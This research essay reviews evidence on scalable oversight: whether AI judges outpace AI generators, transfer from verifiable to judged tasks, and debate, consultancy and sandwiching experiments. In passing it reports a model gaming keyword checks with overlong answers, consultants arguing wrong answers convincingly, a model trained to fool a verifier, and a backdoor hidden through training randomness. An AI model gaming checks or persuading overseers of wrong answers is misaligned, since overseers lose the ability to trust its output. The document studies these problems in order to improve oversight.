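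Training on checkable tasks can also undo some of the progress on open-ended ones. When Yin and colleagues further trained the chat-prompt model on maths problems with a checker, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Its Arena-Hard score hardly changed, so the loss may be specific to one benchmark.

All the open-ended scores come from model judges, which may favour some of the same features as the reward model, such as length. The chat-trained model's answers had a median length of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval 2, compared with about 435 for the models trained with a checker. On Arena-Hard, after adjustment for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still scored 77.0, against 62.8 for the model trained on maths problems with a checker. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the models in nearly the same order but reduced the chat-trained model's lead on AlpacaEval 2 from 31 points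 to 13. The ranking therefore seems more reliable than the size of the differences, though no people rated the answers.

The pattern was the same for an 8-billion-parameter model, the largest in the study. None of the models used extended reasoning. A model that drafts and revises at length might benefit more from habits learned from mathematics, such as rereading its work, but Yin and colleagues didn't test this.

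### Open-ended prompts with automatic rewards

Yin and colleagues conclude that improvement on open-ended tasks requires a reward model. Their experiments can't establish this, because none of their runs combines chat prompts with an automatic check. Other researchers have tried that combination and got good results.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, started from reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini. A model picked out important words from each reference answer and wrote small programs to test features such as length and formatting. During training, ordinary code then checked whether a new answer contained the important words in the right order and passed the other tests. These are the average scores of Qwen2.5-3B-Base on five open-ended benchmarks after training on 10,000 prompts:

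| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Open-ended prompts, random rewards | 11.0 |
| Maths problems, checker | 22.6 |
| Open-ended prompts, reward model | 28.8 |
| Open-ended prompts, automatic checks | 31.1 |

As in Yin and colleagues' study, training on maths problems with a checker improved open-ended work substantially, but much less than training on open-ended prompts did. Random rewards barely helped, so the improvement from mathematics probably didn't come from reinforcement learning alone. The automatic checks did slightly better than a reward model, so improving open-ended work doesn't always require one.

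But an answer can pass these checks without being good. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded answers for the share of important words they contained, regardless of order, the model learned to write excessively long answers that included more of those words, and the average score fell to 17.8. The checks also depend on the reference answers. If GPT-4o-mini's reference answer about a difficult family conversation gave tactless advice, the checks would reward the same advice.

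*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended data into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. With two base models, this beat reinforcement learning from human feedback by an average of 2.6 and 3.29 points across seven open-ended benchmarks. The program can check whether the model chose the option labelled best, but that label still depends on someone's judgement.

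These methods are a more efficient way to train models on existing judgements about quality. They don't show that a model can learn what makes an essay good from problems graded only on the final answer.

### Transfer from one checkable domain to another

More research has covered transfer between checkable domains. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, programming, general knowledge or SQL database queries, then tested each version on the other three domains. They reported lower bounds on accuracy, which the true accuracy very likely exceeds. In nine of the twelve combinations of training and test domains, the bound was higher than the base model's accuracy.

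Training on mathematics helped in every other domain, most of all in general knowledge, where the lower bound on accuracy was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. The worst result came from training on SQL and testing on mathematics, where the bound was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy. The actual drop was probably under two points, because the formula for the bound subtracts about 2.4 points from measured accuracy at 95% confidence, with 4,096 test problems and 64 answers to each.

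Zhu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that mathematical reasoning produces broadly useful representations. Part of the gain in general knowledge, however, might simply come from mathematics training teaching the model to put its final answer in a box. The checkers for both domains looked for the answer inside the same box notation, and a correct general-knowledge answer without the box counted as wrong.

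Broader training still has some advantage. According to *General-Reasoner* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics scored about two points lower than one trained on many subjects on each of three tests of general knowledge and science, but slightly higher on mathematics.

Transfer among these domains is a weaker test than transfer to tasks graded by judgment, because these domains all reward a correct final result. Working step by step, avoiding slips and stating the answer in the expected form help with equations, programs and database queries. These habits also help a model avoid false statements in a summary, but a summary with no false statements can still be tedious or leave out the main point. No checker in these experiments rewarded a model for leaving out unimportant details.

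### Judges trained on problems with known answers

We have much less direct evidence about verifiers. The most useful comes from the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. One part uses questions with checkable answers, and the other uses people's choices between chatbot answers.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge. For each pair of answers, the model solved the problem itself before giving a verdict. Half of the reward was for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict.

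One of their examples shows why the solution earned a reward. The point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the question asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. The original model could solve this problem, but as a judge it preferred an answer of 4. After training, it solved the problem first, got 10, and chose the correct answer.

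Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained two Llama models as judges on 5,000 maths problems and 17,000 requests that people had made to chatbots. The table shows the accuracy of both groups' judges:

| Judge | Training data | Questions with known answers | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Sun and colleagues) | None | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| | Maths | 62.8% | 54.7% |
| | Maths and knowledge questions | 63.1% | 59.8% |
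| | Both, plus human preferences | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Whitehouse and colleagues) | None | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| | Maths and chatbot requests | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Whitehouse and colleagues) | None | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| | Maths and chatbot requests | 72.9% | 66.3% |

The cleanest test of transfer is the Qwen judge that Sun and colleagues trained only on maths. It improved by 6.1 points on questions with known answers but got 5.7 points worse at predicting human preferences. Adding knowledge questions, which also had known answers, returned its accuracy on human preferences to about the original level. That accuracy rose above the original level only when they added human preference data.

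They tested at most 512 comparisons from each part of a benchmark, which gives a standard error of about two points, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Each step also added both more data and a new kind of data. Even so, these results show no sign that learning to judge mathematics helped the model judge open-ended answers.

The training method suggests a possible reason. When a request has many good answers, a judge's own attempt is little help, as with the verifier that writes a second story. Preferring the answer that most resembles that attempt may be worse than judging the two answers on their merits.

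The Llama judges are a less direct test because most of their training data came from chatbot requests. Whitehouse and colleagues had a model answer an altered version of each request and treated that answer as the worse one, so that they knew which answer the judge should prefer. This teaches a judge to notice when an answer misses the point of a request, which is only part of what people care about in an answer.

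Even with that data, the 70-billion-parameter judge improved by 7.2 points on questions with known answers but only 0.4 points on human preferences. Disagreement among people could hide some improvement, since no judge in the comparison scored above 69% on human preferences. But even if this noise halved every difference, the real improvement would be only 0.8 points.

The smaller Llama judge improved on both parts, by 4.5 and 3.9 points, possibly because it had more basic problems to fix. Before training, it changed its verdict in 44% of the pairs with known answers when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Training reduced this to 37%, and a judge less affected by the order should do better on any kind of answer.

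Some other studies seem relevant but don't test this kind of transfer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains judges with what it calls verifiable rewards, but the reward measures agreement with the scores of a "gold-standard judge". A program can check that agreement without being able to check the quality of the answers. The code-trained critic described earlier found errors in answers that weren't code, but finding an error is closer to what a checker tests than recognising a dull story is.

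Skill at judging may not carry over even from one kind of mathematics problem to another. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a model better at judging proofs, but on problems with a final answer, the answers it accepted were no more likely to be correct than before.

None of these studies measured transfer to both writing and judging in the same model, or measured the gap in a judged domain before and after training with a checker. If the results for base models and for the Qwen judge held for a single model, its writing would improve but its judging would not, so the gap would probably narrow. For a model that already follows instructions, both effects might be too small to change the gap much. To test this directly, each of Yin and colleagues' models could choose among its own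 answers to the chat prompts, and people could judge whether the chosen answers were better than the rest.

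## Whether trends in checkable domains carry over to domains without a checker

Researchers can track how well models judge mathematics by comparing their verdicts with an answer key. They can't do this for summaries or research plans, so it is tempting to assume that a favourable trend in mathematics holds there too. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. In checkable domains, judging stays ahead of producing as models improve.
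2. The cause is a general skill of evaluation.
3. That skill also works where no checker exists.
4. When a model recognises a flaw, it can convey the flaw to a human overseer.

Therefore, people with AI assistance will keep pace with AI systems in judged domains.

Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give a 41% chance that all four are true. The conclusion could still be right even if a premise is wrong, because assisted evaluation might work for summaries for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

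### Judging and producing in mathematics

Even in mathematics, the evidence is mixed on whether models stay better at judging answers than at producing them as they improve. The relative generation–verification gap grew with model size in the base models that Song and colleagues tested, but models trained to reason at length gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Verifiers also caught a smaller share of errors when the generator was stronger.

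A model whose own gap has vanished may still be a good judge, and GPT-5's success at filtering olympiad proofs is some evidence for this. Assisted evaluation requires an assistant that keeps catching a large share of the newest generators' errors, but it doesn't require the gap to grow. Some strong models seem to catch enough errors in proofs, but results from a few models at one point in time don't establish a trend.

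Even a clear trend in mathematics would be compatible with very different trends in summaries. In the invented figures below, a verifier always accepts 90% of good answers, and the table gives the share of flawed answers it rejects:

| Domain and explanation | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Summaries, if a general skill is improving | 40% | 50% | 60% |
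| Summaries, if only mathematical skill is improving | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Summaries, if flaws also become more convincing | 40% | 30% | 20% |

The third-generation verifier would raise the share of good summaries from an assumed 50% to 69% if a general skill is improving, to 60% if only mathematical skill is improving, and to 53% if flaws also become more convincing. The figures for mathematics are the same in all three cases.

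### Where the improvement comes from

Developers train models on mathematics and code with automatic checkers, and this training alone may explain why models judge better in those domains. A model trained on thousands of equations can judge a new answer by solving the equation again, which takes skill in mathematics more than skill in evaluation. Consistent with this explanation, the Qwen judge trained only on maths problems improved on questions with known answers but got worse at predicting people's preferences.

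But training with checkers can't be the whole explanation. Song and colleagues found their trend in base models, which learn by predicting text. In a 2022 study, larger models trained without reinforcement learning wrote more helpful critiques of summaries than smaller ones did.

Training text probably also contains more examples of checking in some domains than in others. Teachers and textbooks correct many worked solutions in writing, but few people publish a summary with a list of what it should have included. Song and colleagues suggested a similar reason why smaller models could check word problems but not small Sudoku grids. If they were right, the ability to check answers depends on the training material even among checkable tasks, so it is not fully general.

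### Errors that nobody corrects

Training gradually removes a mathematics judge's bias toward confident prose, because the judge loses reward whenever it favors a confident answer that is wrong. If the people who label summaries share this bias, training a judge on their labels strengthens it.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which one trend failed to carry over. A small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, and a larger model learned from those imperfect labels. On a range of language tasks, the larger models often outperformed the small models, and did better the larger they were. But when the task was to predict which answers people prefer, extra size helped very little. Leike points out that the results on the language tasks alone would have suggested a much larger improvement.

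The experiment tested how models learn from a weak supervisor, which is different from helping a person judge. Leike also cautions that people aren't small models. Still, the experiment used the same method on both kinds of task, and the encouraging trend on one poorly predicted the results on the other.

Some AI researchers argue that the division between verifiable and unverifiable tasks is partly an illusion. A task can look hard to verify because early attempts at it are too poor for any check to rank.

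Suppose we ask successive models to plan a clinical trial and mark each plan against a list of 20 requirements. The first models meet none of them, so every attempt scores zero and the list would be useless for training. Later models meet five, then ten, then fifteen. A doctor who judges only whether a plan is fit to use rejects all of these, and may conclude that models aren't improving. Then a model meets all 20, and the ability seems to have appeared suddenly.

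METR's recent results on open-ended work illustrate how a yes/no verdict can hide progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, one task was to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier.

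This is a good reason not to treat a run of failures as proof of no progress, but a weaker reason to expect judged domains to become checkable. Somebody has to write the list of requirements, and doctors agree far more about what a trial plan needs than readers do about what a story needs. Better attempts can also make checking harder again. Once a plan meets all 20 requirements, the list can't catch any remaining flaws, which may be subtle. Checking may therefore be easiest when models are halfway competent, and get harder as they approach the level where people want to rely on them.

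The argument is also mainly about how well models produce work, and a model could get much better at designing evaluations without getting any better at telling good designs from bad ones.

### Getting a flaw across to the overseer

An assistant that detects a flaw still has to get a person to see it. On the 2022 summaries, the discriminator outperformed critiques by about the same margin for all five models, so those results give no reason to expect that greater scale will close the gap.

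*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* discusses an extreme case in which an AI system predicts biological processes very accurately but can't explain its predictions. If it designs a drug, the people overseeing it can't tell whether the drug is safe without running trials, and the trials would miss side effects that take many years to appear. An equally capable AI assistant wouldn't help them if it couldn't explain its predictions either.

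Leike proposes rejecting anything that nobody can support with evidence. If a program relies on a model's hunch that a large number is prime, the assistant can point out that there is no proof, and the overseer rejects the program. This protects people from a model that is lying about the number, but it also discards programs that would have worked. People might have to use slower programs or do some tasks themselves. In the AXRP interview, Leike argues that these drawbacks matter less for an AI system that does safety research inside a company than for a product competing with rivals. That seems reasonable if the company can wait, but it is less reassuring if other developers are moving faster with systems they don't check.

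Training with a checker can make answers harder for people to judge. In another experiment that Leike describes, the OpenAI team trained a model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct solutions. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and their accuracy fell as training went on.

The team then trained three models in a different arrangement. One tried to solve problems correctly and convince a small verifier, another tried to convince the same verifier of wrong solutions, and the verifier learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. Over successive rounds, people judged the first model's solutions more accurately and quickly, even though training had used the small verifier in their place. But that model solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggests letting a model work privately and then write a readable solution, which the team hadn't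 tried.

These results are mixed evidence on whether a model's output can convey its knowledge. Training for clarity helps, but clarity doesn't come automatically with ability, and the training method needed an answer key to decide which solutions were right. To use it for summaries, a developer would need another way to decide which summaries were wrong.

### The case that evaluation is easier almost everywhere

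Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most domains, and that an overseer with an assistant can use that advantage directly in each one. This optimism doesn't depend on extrapolating from mathematics. The same essay warns against relying on models to generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't, and compares doing so to flying blind.

Many of the examples of judging being easier than doing come from ordinary life. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play. Shoppers can compare phones they could never build, including on how pleasant they are to hold. Employers spend much less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working, and a company that couldn't do this would promote and fire people almost at random.

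Leike's most relevant example is academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours reviewing it. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

Some of the 77% agreement would occur by chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them. With 77% agreement, each would accept about 54% of the papers that the other accepted, more than twice the 25% expected by chance. The reviewers were therefore detecting something in about 1% of the time it took to write the papers, but their agreement doesn't establish whether it was quality or a shared taste.

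Sceptics object that a few hours are enough to recognise a bad paper but often not enough to tell whether a respectable one is right or useful. Psychologists, for example, spent years building on findings that had passed peer review but later failed to replicate. Evaluating research may well be somewhat easier than doing it, but a plan to hand safety research to AI systems depends on the much stronger claim that evaluation is easy enough for people to catch serious mistakes in a large volume of work.

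One reply is that research can succeed despite some bad judgements. If many AI researchers pursue different ideas at once, follow-up work will expose some of the weak ones, and no single mistake has to be disastrous. This argument holds only if the AI reviewers don't all miss the same kind of flaw.

Leike accepts that judging work is sometimes harder than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that scrambled data is an encrypted picture of one. Work designed to deceive is also harder to judge. For example, someone can plant a hidden behaviour in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick will see nothing wrong with the code.

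Nutritional supplements, another of Leike's exceptions, are closer to the problem with judged domains. Buyers can't tell whether a supplement contains what the label promises or does them any good, and low-quality products often flood the market. Football fans, by contrast, have a scoreboard, and phone buyers soon find out how long the battery lasts. Evaluation seems to be reliably easy where judges eventually learn whether they were right, which judges of summaries and research plans often don't.

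Leike also argues that if people couldn't evaluate safety research more easily than they produce it, human research would struggle too, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else and every developer would have to find the solution independently. This is a strong reason to think that people can evaluate some safety research, but it doesn't show that they will keep up as AI systems produce more of it.

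### Withholding an existing checker

Researchers can test assisted evaluation on a checkable task by withholding the checker while an overseer judges answers with an assistant's help. They then use the checker to see how often the overseer was right.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used this design on nine tasks, with weaker models as judges in place of human overseers. The models are now old, but few studies have covered as many kinds of task. The judge chose between two answers to a question. In a debate, two stronger models argued for opposite answers. In "consultancy", one stronger model argued for one answer, which might be wrong.

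Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy on every task. Debate also clearly improved on letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, although giving the judge the article worked better still. It brought little or no advantage over the judge alone on tasks such as mathematics, logic and science questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. All nine tasks had known answers, so a method's success on one checkable task was a poor guide even to its success on other checkable tasks.

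When a consultant could choose which answer to defend, the judge found it equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong. Training the consultant with such a judge could therefore reinforce its mistakes. In debates, judges were less likely to accept a wrong answer that the debater had chosen.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, repeated the test with newer models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the stronger model defended its solution without a critic. Their score averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

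| Task | Stronger model (share it solves) | Judge (share it solves) | Improvement in judging from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

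Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. The difference in solving ability doesn't explain which pairings benefited. The difference was almost the same for the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, but debate helped only the Qwen judge.

The critic's own generation–verification gap didn't predict the benefit either. Two factors did: whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and whether the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the pairings where debate failed, judges checked much less often when a critic was added. They summarised the disagreement as if reporting a witness's testimony.

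This is a serious problem for using the gap to forecast how well oversight will work. A model can be much better at judging than at producing and still not help an overseer who judges equally well or who doesn't check its output. Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues present both their explanation and its extension to less checkable work as hypotheses. The three successful pairings were also the most capable ones, so general ability might account for part of the result.

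In assisted evaluation, a single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Skipping those rounds could reduce the resources needed.

The design has a weakness that better models won't remove. The judge has already been trained on similar problems with a checker, and hiding the checker during the experiment doesn't undo that training. A stricter version would leave a whole checkable domain out of the training. For instance, developers could train a judge with checkers for mathematics and code but never for database queries, then score it on database queries. If its judgement improved there too, that would be much better evidence of a general skill.

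### Using experts as the standard

Where no checker exists, researchers can test whether non-experts with an AI assistant reach the same verdicts as experts. This is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. For example, people with no legal training might use a model to judge legal advice, and lawyers would then check their verdicts.

In the AXRP interview, Leike describes a preliminary attempt in which people who couldn't program used an assistant to look for problems in code, but didn't know what to ask it. An overseer apparently needs some knowledge of the subject before help is useful, so this design can't use complete beginners. Leike also points out that experts make mistakes, that safety researchers disagree about what good safety research is, and that their time is expensive.

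Evans (2026) reports a much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They judged each idea's novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true, and whether they would want to adopt it. Leading models' ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings, and telling the models to answer as a scientist or giving them relevant literature helped only slightly.

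Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, did much better after training on the scientists' ratings, beating the leading models by up to 27% and closing the gap to the consistency of human peer reviewers. General improvement in models hadn't been enough to match the experts' taste. These results support the view that errors in judged domains persist when nobody corrects them, and show that people can correct some of them without a checker.

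But the scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, and they valued likely truth above novelty. A model that learns from their ratings will learn those preferences too. A judge that agrees with the experts might therefore reject an unusual idea that later turns out to be important.

### Waiting for outcomes

Some judgements can't be checked today but can be checked later. An overseer might use an AI assistant to choose between two forecasts of next year's inflation, and the official figures would later show which was closer. This kind of test doesn't depend on expert opinion, and the models can't have learned the answer in training if the event happens afterwards.

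Testing forecasts against outcomes is slow because luck affects the scores. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives each event in a series a 70% chance, and another gives each 50%. Their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.25, where lower is better. But the first forecaster scores worse whenever an event doesn't happen, which is about three times in ten. Its expected lead reaches two standard errors only after about 84 independent events.

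Outcomes arrive fastest for code, because a computer can run it as soon as the overseer has given a verdict. In one experiment, which Leike counts as a test of this kind, contractors chose between two programs without running them, and the result was inconclusive. The outcomes also arrived in seconds, so they provide little evidence about forecasts over months or years.

Waiting is also the wrong approach for some questions. Leike's example is whether an AI agent's actions harmed somebody, which no one would want to learn by letting the harm happen. Outcomes can't settle matters of taste either. A novel's sales, for example, depend partly on its publisher's marketing.

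### Comparing tasks by how much of them is checkable

Researchers could also rank tasks by how much of the work a checker covers and test whether judging improves more slowly as that share falls. If judging improved at the same rate across the whole range, extending the trend to domains without a checker would be much easier to justify.

Other differences between tasks can easily distort such comparisons, as they did in the 2022 study. Researchers could reduce this problem by planting different kinds of flaw in the same text and measuring how often successive models help people find each kind. A summary of a company's accounts could contain a wrong figure, which a program could catch; a false statement about strategy, which a careful reader could catch; and a poor choice of what to leave out, which is a matter of judgement. If people got better at finding only the wrong figures, the trend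 in checkable work would be a poor guide to the rest.

The existing results come from looser comparisons. METR's study of open-source maintainers gave weak evidence that models improved faster at passing tests than at writing changes the maintainers would accept. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that measures judgement directly, unlike the design of new evaluations. The same article says OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the tasks METR had used before. METR's earlier tasks were both easier and more verifiable, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of verifiability.

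Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. This leaves both optimists and sceptics without measurements to show whether there is a trend in judged domains.

### Faster development and slower testing

How much the uncertainty matters depends partly on how quickly models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, or 1.4 times when other developers'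 models were included.

METR thought AI's contribution to the research caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't see whether hard-to-verify work, such as choosing research directions, was slowing progress.

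The estimate covers well-specified tasks and doesn't measure how well models judge summaries or research plans. If their judgment in those domains is still improving at the old rate while their ability to produce work improves faster, overseers have less time to prepare, because models that would have outgrown a method of oversight in two years would outgrow it in one.

In science, checking already seems to be falling behind. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that as AI made some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moved towards experiments and validation. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports figures from their survey of 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time by using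 AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

These are scientists' own estimates, and the survey may have included too many frequent users of AI because it recruited through online panels. The bottleneck also isn't a direct measure of the generation–verification gap, since a laboratory test can take weeks while cells grow, however good anyone's judgement is.

AI can make ideas easier to produce without making them easier to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the most urgent question for science policymakers and funders. A computer can check a formal proof, but to confirm what a protein does, researchers have to make it and test it in a living system. A laboratory with 100 proposed proteins and time to test ten has to choose among them before it has any results. A model that chose well would be very valuable,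 but to find out whether a model chooses well, the laboratory would also have to test some of the proteins it rejected.
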